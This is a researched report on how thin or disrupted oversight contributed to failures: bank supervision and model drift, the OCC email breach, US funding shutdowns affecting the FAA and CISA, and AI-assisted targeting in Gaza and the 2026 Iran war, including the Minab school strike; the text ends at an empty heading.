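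These comparisons suggest that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of failing or receiving one of the two worst ratings in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks already rated 3 or worse, the reduction is about eight points. The estimates depend on the assumption that trouble at neighbouring banks affects a bank only by taking its supervisors' time. That would be false in a regional recession, which would hurt all the banks at once. Eisenbach and colleagues adjust for each bank's current rating, which should capture much of this effect, and the other two comparisons give broadly similar results.

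The number of Federal Reserve supervisors rose by about half after the 2007–09 crisis. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if the 2014 staff had been in place in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and just after it. That reduction is worthwhile but modest, which suggests that most of the distress had other causes. Even with the larger staff, supervisors spent over 20% fewer hours on small banks after 2008, allowing for size and risk, because they put so much more effort into large ones. Risk fell at large banks and rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. Preventing another systemic crisis may justify that, although the small banks' customers did not make the choice.

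Most accounts attribute the 2007–09 crisis to weak rules, supervisors' poor incentives or too much faith in markets. Eisenbach and colleagues found only one earlier work on the crisis that discussed supervisory resources. The British financial regulator did consider its supervisors' attention in an internal review of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run in September 2007. The review, published in 2008, found that too few people had supervised the bank and that they had too little contact with it. This neglect came before the panic rather than resulting from it, and it left the regulator knowing too little about the bank when the run began.

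### What the Federal Reserve paused in March 2020

On 24 March 2020 the Federal Reserve (2020) said it would temporarily reduce its examinations, especially at the smallest banks, to avoid disrupting banks that were trying to help their customers and to focus on monitoring how banks were coping. It would greatly reduce regular examinations of banks with less than $100 billion in assets, except for work that was urgent or critical to the bank's safety or to consumer protection, according to the Philadelphia Fed. Orrick's *Fed recalibrates supervisory activities during Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) reported that all examinations moved off-site and that banks got another 90 days to fix less serious problems. The Fed deferred a significant portion of the examinations planned for the second quarter even at large institutions, according to its *Supervisory Developments*.

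The Fed relaxed its rules by giving banks more time and diverted attention by moving its staff to other work. There was a reasonable case for this. Banks were handling a flood of requests from borrowers, and examinations take up their staff's time. Tougher supervision can also reduce lending, which governments badly wanted to keep going that spring. In a study of failing banks, Luck, Correia and Verner found that stricter supervision lowered the deposit insurer's costs but reduced credit.

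The pause was much milder than the collapse in the thrifts' supervision. The Fed's supervisors stayed in contact with banks, large banks still had to submit their capital plans by 6 April, and the Fed announced in June that it would resume examining all banks. Three months of fewer examinations would not leave much time for risky lending to grow as it did after the move to Dallas. But the timing was bad for anyone relying on examiners to check banks' models. The models started to go wrong that spring, when a routine look at how a lender tests its credit model would have been easy to postpone as less than critical.

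### How banks' models coped with the pandemic

When the Bank of England surveyed British banks in 2020, about a third said the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse. The models had learned from years without lockdowns or sudden mass unemployment, so this was the same distribution shift that affected hospitals' sepsis alerts. About half of the banks also said machine learning and data science had become more important to them because of the pandemic. The true share of banks whose models got worse could be higher, because the banks assessed their own models and those that did not monitor them closely might not have noticed a decline.

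Emergency help for borrowers can hide whether a lender's model predicted missed payments correctly. In 2020 many lenders let customers suspend their payments without recording them as behind. Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans and its model predicts that 300 borrowers will fall behind. The pandemic leaves 800 unable to pay, but 650 of them suspend their payments. The lender therefore records only 150 borrowers as behind, and the model appears to have overestimated the number in trouble when it greatly underestimated it. A tester who compares predictions with recorded outcomes, as the guidance recommends, could adjust the model in the wrong direction.

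Checking the model's input data would give an earlier warning. If the share of applicants who have recently lost their jobs triples, the bank can tell that the old tests no longer apply without waiting for defaults. Its staff can also count payment holidays separately. Both checks need someone with the time and authority to stop trusting a model that appears to be doing well, and an examiner is one of the few outsiders who could insist on it.

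### Would AI make a panic too fast for supervisors?

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have argued since 2024 that AI could make financial crises much faster. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to hold its investments and keep lending to other banks, or to sell and withdraw. Holding is usually more profitable if the others also hold, but if they are about to sell, a bank does better by selling first, because the last seller gets the worst price. AI systems can gather information about a shock and act on it much faster than people can. If several of them predict that the others will sell, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

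Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could sometimes make markets more stable. If AI systems judge a shock to be temporary, they might all hold their positions and calm the market sooner than people would. AI could make small disturbances milder but rare crises worse. Long calm periods would then give supervisors little practice and little evidence of danger. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them to banks' AI systems, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically.

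Very fast panics don't require AI, however. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, partly because they could bank online and many of them were technology companies that talked to one another. No examiner could have done much that day. But the Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank already had 31 open supervisory findings, and that supervisors had been too slow to make it fix its problems. The speed of the run mattered less than this delay over the preceding year or more, when ordinary supervision could still have helped. Exchanges can also halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, which gives people time to think no matter how fast the sellers' software is.

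That reply is persuasive about a run on one badly managed bank, but weaker for a shock in which many sound institutions sell at once, since supervisors may have found nothing wrong with any of them beforehand. Trading halts also can't stop banks from refusing to renew loans to one another, because those loans don't go through an exchange. Danielsson and Uthemann's mechanism is plausible but remains a prediction, and nobody has yet studied a crisis that AI systems clearly drove.

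American supervisors have made limited preparations for such a crisis. The April 2026 guidance covers older statistical models and simpler kinds of AI, but leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are new and changing quickly. This is a large gap, because newer and more capable systems are the most relevant to Danielsson and Uthemann's argument. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage the risks of these systems under their general duties. The agencies also said they planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

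In 2026, the International Monetary Fund warned that cyberattacks were becoming faster and more automated, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*. Attackers also target supervisors, and had already hacked the OCC.

### The hack of the OCC

On 11 February 2025 Microsoft told the OCC about unusual activity in its e-mail system. Someone was reading employees' mail through a service account, which normally lets software do routine jobs. The account had administrator privileges, so it could open many mailboxes. The OCC confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised and disabled the account. Intruders had been reading e-mails since May 2023. They had accessed more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 messages, including those of senior supervisors, according to Banking Dive.

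The OCC was slow to recognise how serious the breach was. On 26 February the OCC (2025) announced that a limited number of accounts were affected and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident involving highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that some banks learned the extent of the breach only from the press in April.

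Banks had good reason to worry, because the material they regularly give the OCC includes reports on weaknesses in their own cyber defences, which would be very useful to anyone planning to attack them. JPMorgan and BNY stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. Bank of America also restricted its sharing and moved information to channels it considered more secure, according to The Paypers. These accounts come mostly from unnamed sources, and the banks mostly declined to comment.

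The OCC lost access to the banks' information because the banks no longer trusted the way it was sent. The agency still had all its examiners and the same legal right to the information. An examiner reviewing a credit model would still have needed its documentation, test results and perhaps a large file of loan data, but the bank might no longer send them in the usual way. When travel restrictions kept FDA inspectors out of factories, the agency could at least ask for records electronically. In the OCC's case, the electronic route failed, and examiners could get around the problem by working on site.

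The episode shows that a bank can restrict its supervisor's access on its own initiative, at least for a while, when it has a good security reason. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' decision signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That seems too strong, because the OCC said its on-site examiners still had access to the information they needed. Large banks have examiners on their premises who can read documents there, but a smaller bank supervised mostly from a distance would have been harder to examine if it had made the same decision. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, defended the banks to Sagalow (2025), saying they have legal duties to keep other people's information confidential.

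Citigroup did not change its practice. Robertson and colleagues link this to a consent order, a binding agreement to fix earlier failings, which put the bank under closer OCC oversight than its rivals. Banking Dive's source said instead that Citi had not usually e-mailed classified information to the OCC, though both explanations could be true. If the second is right, Citi could continue as before because it already used a safer method, which the other banks and the OCC could have adopted before the attack.

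The breach also took up some of supervisors' time. The OCC brought in experts from several of its bank supervision departments to help find out what was in the stolen messages. Reading 150,000 e-mails at two minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. A contractor did some of the reviewing, but only people who understood the banks could judge how damaging a message might be.

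### How sharing was restored

The OCC reset the passwords and other credentials for its whole Microsoft system and tightened its settings. In a letter to bank chief executives on 14 April, the OCC (2025) said two outside security firms had found no sign that the intruders had moved into its other systems. It also asked both firms to examine BankNet, its website for banks, and Large File Transfer, a system many banks use to send supervisory information. In the meantime, examiners would work out secure ways to exchange information with each bank that had concerns.

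Paper and flash drives were possible but slow substitutes. An encrypted platform is more practical, and the deposit insurer already used a secure e-mail portal it had set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Sagalow. American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses* reported that banking associations asked regulators to follow the same security practices they expect of banks. The request is hard to dispute, because supervisors keep information about the weaknesses of all the banks they oversee in one place. It is unclear when JPMorgan, BNY and Bank of America resumed normal sharing, or whether they returned to the old methods.

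The alternatives to e-mail could also become unavailable. In late February 2026 the OCC found a vulnerability in BankNet and related systems and temporarily suspended access to them, according to Independent Banker's *OCC reports BankNet vulnerability* (2026). The OCC listed nine systems, including Large File Transfer and a system for assessing money-laundering risk. It fixed the flaw on 26 February and had not found that any outsider had seen confidential bank information. It later brought the systems back online with closer monitoring. Shutting them down was probably the right decision, but it temporarily closed the channels that banks worried about the OCC's e-mail would have needed.

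## Two US funding shutdowns: the Boeing 737 MAX fix and the cyber agency

Bank fees fund the OCC, so its examiners keep working when Congress fails to pass a budget. Most federal overseers depend on money that Congress votes each year, and when it runs out, the law sends many of their staff home. A shutdown in the winter of 2018–19 affected the aviation regulator while it and Boeing were correcting the 737 MAX's flight software after a fatal crash. Another in 2026 affected the agency that defends civilian computer networks, shortly before a war with Iran and the arrival of AI models that are very good at finding software flaws. Both agencies had other problems, which makes the effect of the shutdowns hard to isolate.

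### How a lapse in appropriations works

The Antideficiency Act generally bars federal agencies from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) traces the modern shutdown to two legal opinions that the attorney general issued in 1980 and 1981. Before then, agencies often cut back a little and kept operating. Now they have to furlough most people whose funding has lapsed, sending them home without pay until Congress acts. Exempt employees keep working because their pay comes from money that has not run out, such as fees. Excepted employees also keep working, because the law allows their work to continue without funding, mostly to protect life or property, and they normally get paid afterwards.

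Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Procedures Relating to a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025), work qualifies as protecting life or property only if the risk is "real, not hypothetical or speculative" and so imminent that the work cannot wait. Furloughed employees may not work, even as volunteers.

This test favours response over prevention. A technician stopping an attack on a water utility passes easily, but a colleague who was going to check the same utility for weaknesses probably doesn't, because nobody can point to an attack that the check would prevent. The department's list of work that stops includes planning, research, auditing, most regulation and most training. Managers can ask to recall someone to protect life or property, but they must explain what would go wrong without that person, which is hard when the person's job is to look for problems nobody has found yet.

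The department's plan shows that the rule affects some parts of the department more than others. These are the plan's estimates for some of those parts at the start of a funding lapse, with percentages calculated from them.

| Part of the department | Staff | Kept at work | Furloughed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport security | 64,130 | 61,197 | 5% |
| Customs and border protection | 67,792 | 63,243 | 7% |
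| Disaster management | 24,925 | 20,975 | 16% |
| Inspector general | 766 | 302 | 61% |
| Cybersecurity and infrastructure security | 2,540 | 889 | 65% |
| Science and technology | 529 | 31 | 94% |

The inspector general's office, which audits the department, loses about three-fifths of its staff during a shutdown, while most of the officers whose conduct it examines stay at work. The figures are approximate because the department counted its staff on several dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026).

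A continuity plan doesn't solve this problem. The department keeps a separate list of "essential" employees for events such as a terrorist attack, but being on it does not make someone excepted when funding lapses. Stopgap funding helps only partly, because it pays salaries but slows hiring and generally can't pay for projects that had no funding the year before. These limits are a problem for an agency with a new task, such as evaluating AI models.

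### The 737 MAX software fix

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Attention soon turned to the plane's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. A wrong sensor reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down unnecessarily. MCAS was automation that followed fixed rules written by engineers, not AI that learned from data. The case matters here because a regulator had to approve a correction to software already in use.

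Boeing's planned update would limit how far MCAS could move the tail after a faulty reading, so pilots could still pull the nose up. It would also change cockpit displays, manuals and training. Boeing worked on it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lost its funding in the shutdown.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash |
| 22 December | Shutdown begins |
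| Early January 2019 | Original target for the update |
| 25 January | Shutdown ends |
| 10 March | A 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11 March | Boeing says the update will be on planes by April at the latest |
| 13 March | The United States grounds the 737 MAX |

Two days after the second crash, the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to US officials, the shutdown had delayed work on the update by five weeks. The report, summarised in WKBW's *Software fix to Boeing 737 Max 8 planes delayed*, also attributed the delay to disagreements between Boeing and the FAA over technical questions and how extensive the update should be. Boeing would not comment. The FAA said the shutdown had played no part in the delay, according to the financial news site ForexLive.

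Both accounts come from interested parties. The FAA would not want to admit that a safety fix had stalled in its offices, and officials might prefer to blame a shutdown rather than the agency's own judgement. A five-week delay is plausible, since it matches the length of the shutdown and the FAA had furloughed many of its staff. The two causes could also have made each other worse, because Boeing could not settle a technical argument with furloughed engineers.

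Even if the officials were right, the shutdown accounts for only five of the roughly 12 to 16 weeks by which the target slipped, from early January to April. Without those five weeks, Boeing's April target would have fallen between late February and late March. The Ethiopian crash happened in the middle of that range, so the update might or might not have reached the plane in time. The April target was itself far too optimistic, since the FAA did not clear the 737 MAX to fly again until November 2020.

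A source briefed on the discussions told the Journal that the FAA accepted the delay because its experts and Boeing saw no imminent safety threat. That is close to the test for who may work during a shutdown. The FAA recalled thousands of inspectors from furlough that winter because of safety concerns, so it could presumably have recalled the people reviewing MCAS if it had thought the software was urgent. It could also have grounded the plane after the first crash, without any new software. The shutdown may well have slowed the fix, but there is no good evidence that it caused the second crash. The decision to keep the plane flying before the fix was ready seems much more important, and the FAA would have faced that decision even without a shutdown.

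### What CISA does about AI

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can order civilian federal agencies to fix security problems. For the companies and local governments that run power grids, hospitals and water systems, it mostly provides warnings, assessments, exercises and help after an attack. It also keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to be using.

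CISA's role in overseeing AI is to provide guidance and response, such as warning people about flaws that AI systems have found and helping them deal with AI-assisted attacks. It cannot license an AI model or order a developer to withdraw one. Its role became much more important in the spring of 2026, as models such as Anthropic's Mythos proved able to find software flaws at scale. Such models can help attackers break into systems as well as help defenders fix them.

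A draft of the president's order on AI security would have had CISA help the Treasury set up a clearing house for software flaws and fixes, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* reports that CISA is also helping to build a classified system for judging which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. That system would not by itself give CISA the power to stop a model's release.

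### What stopped in February 2026

The department's funding lapsed on 14 February 2026, for the third time in less than five months, while Congress was deadlocked over immigration enforcement. An earlier law had funded immigration enforcement separately, so the shutdown affected CISA much more than it affected immigration officers.

Three days earlier, CISA's acting director had told Congress in *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts* (Gottumukkala, 2026) that the agency would keep 888 of its 2,341 employees (38%) at work during a shutdown. They would respond to imminent threats, share urgent information about flaws and attacks, and run the 24-hour operations centre, but they would not write new security guidance or develop new technical tools. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Shutdown Impacts* (2026) lists security assessments for infrastructure owners, exercises and training among the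 work that CISA would cancel. Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026) reported that staff would also be unable to scan for weaknesses before attackers found them.

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws shows how a service can continue while the oversight attached to it lapses. Federal agencies have to fix the flaws on the list, and CISA had added 257 since January 2025, or about five a week. SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026) predicted that the remaining analysts would keep adding the most urgent flaws, though more slowly, because they must confirm that someone is exploiting a flaw and find out whether a patch exists. It did not expect them to be allowed to follow up with agencies that had failed to act, so CISA would probably stop checking whether agencies had fixed the flaws.

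Rule-making stopped as well. A 2022 law required CISA to write a rule on how infrastructure operators report cyberattacks. Such reports could help officials notice a new pattern of AI-assisted attacks. The rule was due in October 2025, a deadline later moved to May 2026. CISA was still finalising it on 10 September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). By then the rule was more than three months late, longer than the lapse had lasted, so the lapse probably explains only part of the delay.

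### War, recall and reopening

The Iran war began on 28 February, two weeks into the shutdown. S&P Global (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike saw a surge in activity by pro-Iranian Russian hackers over the next few days, but had not verified the hackers' claims to have broken into American industrial systems. In April, CISA and other agencies said that Iran-aligned hackers had disrupted control systems in several infrastructure sectors.

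No one has shown a connection between the furloughs and those attacks. Nick Andersen, who had taken over as acting director, said that Iran had targeted unsecured devices connected to the internet. A security assessment can find such devices, and CISA had suspended its assessments. But CISA could never visit every operator, and there is no evidence that it had planned to visit any of the victims that spring.

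The American Gas Association told S&P Global that it had been preparing since the staff cuts of 2025, when it identified the government programmes its members relied on and worked out how to replace them. Replacing them is harder for small towns, which Gottumukkala described as having less money and fewer IT staff than businesses of similar size. The American Public Power Association was less worried about the shutdown because it had close contacts among the officials still working.

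Andersen told Congress on 25 March that about 60% of his workforce was on furlough. According to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*, he said the remaining work was necessary but "not sufficient to get ahead of the threat". A few weeks earlier, six members of a specialist team that hunts for intruders had given notice in a single day. Andersen wanted Congress to restore his funding, so he had reason to stress the damage. But such specialists are hard to replace, and those who left would not return when the shutdown ended.

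On 3 April the president ordered the department to pay all its staff. The money came from a $10 billion fund that Congress had provided for border security. In the week of 13 April the department called its furloughed employees back to work, about eight weeks after they had gone home. It said that a broad range of jobs now served the purpose for which the money still available had been provided, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS Forces Staff to Return to Work Without Pay As Shutdown Continues*. The limits on who could work were evidently more flexible than they had looked in February, although the Congressional Research Service lists whether the fund can legally be used this way as an open question.

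The recall brought back CISA's staff, but the agency still couldn't do all of its work. Any spending other than salaries still needed a legal exception, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026), so an assessor could be back at work but have no money to travel to a power station. On 16 April Andersen told Congress that the agency still wasn't allowed to do much of its preparation and outreach. CISA also cancelled its summer internships for students on a government cybersecurity scholarship, which had been one of the ways it recruited.

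The lapse ended on 30 April after 75 full days, the longest in the department's history. According to The Washington Times (2026), the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said his department had still been able to do its job but could not take on everything people brought to it. The Coast Guard, also part of the department, had a backlog of 15,000 merchant sailors' credentials by the end of March and had expected to stop safety inspections of commercial ships. Nobody seems to have counted the assessments CISA cancelled.

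### How many people the shutdown cost

After the shutdown, Mullin said that CISA was "down 1,100 people". The Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* (2026) took this to mean that more than 1,000 employees had left because of the shutdown. That is almost certainly wrong. CISA had 2,341 employees just before the shutdown, so losing 1,100 would have left about 1,240, but in June MeriTalk (2026) still gave CISA's latest reported workforce as 2,389.

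Mullin's figure of 1,100 makes more sense as a count of departures since January 2025, when CISA had about 3,300 employees. MeriTalk's *CISA loses workers as DHS shutdown drags on* gives that staffing figure and 2,540 for May 2025. By February 2026, roughly 960 people had left. If Mullin's figure was accurate and covered the whole period, about 140 people, or one in eight of the total, left during or just after the shutdown. This is a rough estimate, since both starting figures are rounded.

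Most of the earlier losses came from the administration's buyouts and job cuts. Some of those cuts came during the previous shutdown, in October 2025, when the White House carried out a threat to fire federal workers during the funding lapse. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025) quotes a department spokeswoman saying the layoffs were part of getting CISA "back on mission". The permanent layoffs were a separate decision from the temporary furloughs that a lapse requires, even though both happened in the same month.

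The earlier cuts may have made little difference to how many people worked during the 2026 shutdown. The September 2025 plan would have kept 889 of CISA's 2,540 employees at work, and in February the agency kept 888 of 2,341. Perhaps the number of excepted jobs hardly changed because it depended on which functions the law allowed. If so, a larger CISA would have sent more people home without keeping many more at work. It might still have had better people to choose from and more staff to clear the backlog.

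The cuts made outside the shutdown mattered much more. Cybersecurity Dive reported in January 2026, before the long lapse began, that CISA had lost key staff, an entire division had been gutted and vital operations had faltered. At the March hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw pointed out that CISA had closed advisory committees and information-sharing centres well before it paused its meetings with industry.

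The cuts and the White House's distrust of CISA also explain its small part in the response to Mythos better than the shutdown does. CISA never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it did not get early access to Mythos, although other agencies did. According to Axios, the president associates CISA with its former director's defence of the 2020 election. One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". The furloughs overlapped with the first weeks of the response and can't have helped, but CISA still had no leading role after it reopened. Some experts doubted that it had been very effective at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts.

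### The road safety regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lost staff without a shutdown. It investigates crashes involving partially automated cars and requires manufacturers to report crashes in which automated driving systems were in use. In February 2025, the cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk eliminated some of the agency's jobs, Condon (2025) reported in *Musk’s DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency*. The cuts affected the office that deals with vehicle automation. Musk runs Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating, and had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology.

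NHTSA called the cuts "modest" and said it was still considerably larger than four years earlier. That may be true of the whole agency, but one specialist office can still be short of staff if, for example, the agency has hired crash-test engineers but has too few people who understand driving software.

There had been no federal funding lapse for six years when these jobs were lost, so a shutdown did not cause the losses. The later shutdown in October 2025 covered the whole government, including NHTSA's parent, the Department of Transportation, while the long one in 2026 covered only homeland security. In its plan for another lapse, the Department of Transportation (2026) expected to furlough 10,552 of its 44,625 employees, or 24%. Most of those who would keep working were protecting life or property, and the department also includes the FAA. Furloughed employees would return when funding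 resumed, but experts who had lost their jobs would not.

### CISA at the end of 2026

The administration has since decided that CISA needs more people. In June, Mullin told Congress that the agency needed about 600 new employees and that rebuilding it would probably take a year, according to The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee* (2026). But the administration's budget proposal for the next fiscal year would eliminate nearly 900 more posts.

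DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance by September. If all of them joined and nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,640 people, still a fifth fewer than in January 2025. Mullin has said that CISA doesn't need to replace everyone it lost, and a smaller agency with the right specialists might do well. But outsiders know little about which skills it has lost or how its services have suffered. In a letter published in August, Rep. Walkinshaw and other members of Congress asked the GAO to find out (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026).

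CISA's October strategy sets a year-long schedule for reviewing its services and reporting progress (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November the president nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief at the data company Palantir, to lead the agency, which had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). Mullin's year of rebuilding starts only when the Senate confirms a director, so it would last until the end of 2027 at the earliest. CISA is also losing Lindsey Cerkovnik, its head of vulnerability response (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). She helped run its tracking of software flaws, the part of its work that the new AI models are likely to increase most.

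## AI-assisted targeting in the Gaza and Iran wars

The funding lapse that sent most of CISA's staff home in February 2026 did not affect the Defense Department, which went to war with Iran two weeks later. American forces used AI to help choose their targets, and on the first day they hit a girls' primary school. About a year before the war, the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who worked on preventing such mistakes, so the war did not cause that shortage. Israeli officers in Gaza, by contrast, said that checks became cursory after the fighting started.

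### What a targeting aid does

An AI targeting aid combines information from many sources, proposes places or people to attack, and ranks them. The American military mainly uses the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the current version merges satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask it for a list of missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. It suggests which unit should attack and with which weapon. After a strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, was added to Palantir's system in late 2024.

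In AI-assisted targeting, a person still has to order the strike. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action. Such weapons normally need a special Pentagon review, which officials can waive in urgent cases.

In the American process, people have several chances to catch a mistake:

1. Intelligence vetting: analysts check that what the military believes about a site is correct and current. This step is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
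2. Legal review: military lawyers advise on whether the law allows the attack. Planners also keep a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals.
3. Commander approval: a commander decides whether to attack, and must distinguish military targets from civilian ones.
4. Assessment after the strike: staff find out what the weapon hit and whether it harmed civilians, so that the military can learn from mistakes.

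An error in the intelligence can pass through all the later checks. If the file describes a school as a naval facility, the lawyer will probably find the attack lawful, and the commander will have no obvious reason to refuse it. The damage report may even record the strike as a success, because the missile hit the intended coordinates.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known account of rushed checks is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to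 confirm the person was a man.

At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man who shared a militant's name, which was one of the errors the officers described. According to Abraham's sources, the army approved routine use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after a review of several hundred names in which the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly.

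The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and its information systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", a statement that Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also quotes. Abraham's account depends on a few people whom outsiders can't question. But they had worked with the system, and the military did not say how long its reviews took. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules required an independent examination and officers under pressure treated it as a formality.

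The officers linked the change directly to the war. Before it, they said, the army had used this kind of attack only against senior commanders and had spent much longer confirming each target. Then their superiors wanted far more targets, and the officers avoided a backlog by spending less time on each one, as the reviewers in the invented office could have done. The checks got shorter partly because the work surged and partly because the army decided to relax its rules, since it could have kept the slower check and attacked fewer people.

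### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces over the first 38 days, Klare reports. These figures average out to at least one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the 38 days.

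These figures don't measure how long officers spent reviewing each target, because many officers worked at once and planners had time to draw up the opening targets before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but people always made the final decision. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that officers had so little time to review the intelligence that mistakes would follow. Neither said how long an American officer typically spent on a target, so it is unclear whether the American checks were as brief as the one described in Gaza.

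It is also hard to tell how much of the list came from AI. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a month into the war, Chatham House warned that outsiders did not know exactly how the military was using Maven. A system could "suggest" a target by finding it in new images or by ranking a site that had been in a database for decades, a difference that matters a great deal in the case of the school.

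### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while others struck naval targets nearby. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, and the highest came early. In March, ProPublica cited Iranian health officials for a toll above 165, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175. Chatham House put the Iranian figure at 168 or more. Later counts are lower and more detailed. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, reported at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, attributed the figure of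 156 to the local prosecutor and added an independent count of 157, including 123 children. The later figures are probably more accurate, but as of July nobody had a complete list of the dead, according to an Associated Press report from 95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. Turse reported that, by 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had blamed an American "targeting error". The government still has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it.

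### The note that never reached the database

American databases had listed the school's site as military for years. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. Builders had apparently finished walling the school off from the base by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

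One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But that tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the planners never saw the note. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry, according to The Decoder. Middle East Eye, citing the New York Times, reported that officers at Central Command then used the outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike.

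The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the GAO pointed out serious problems with the system in 2020. The effect resembles the FDA's loss of access to factories in 2020, but at the Pentagon this was normal and not caused by an emergency.

The planners' satellite images were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the playground was already there. If the images were as sharp as the commercial ones, someone who looked closely might have recognised a school even without the analyst's note. The missing connection between databases therefore explains why the label was wrong, but it may not explain why nobody questioned it.

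Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the military was short of people skilled in verifying intelligence, the most basic check, long before anyone cut the staff who worked on civilian harm.

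### Did AI choose the school?

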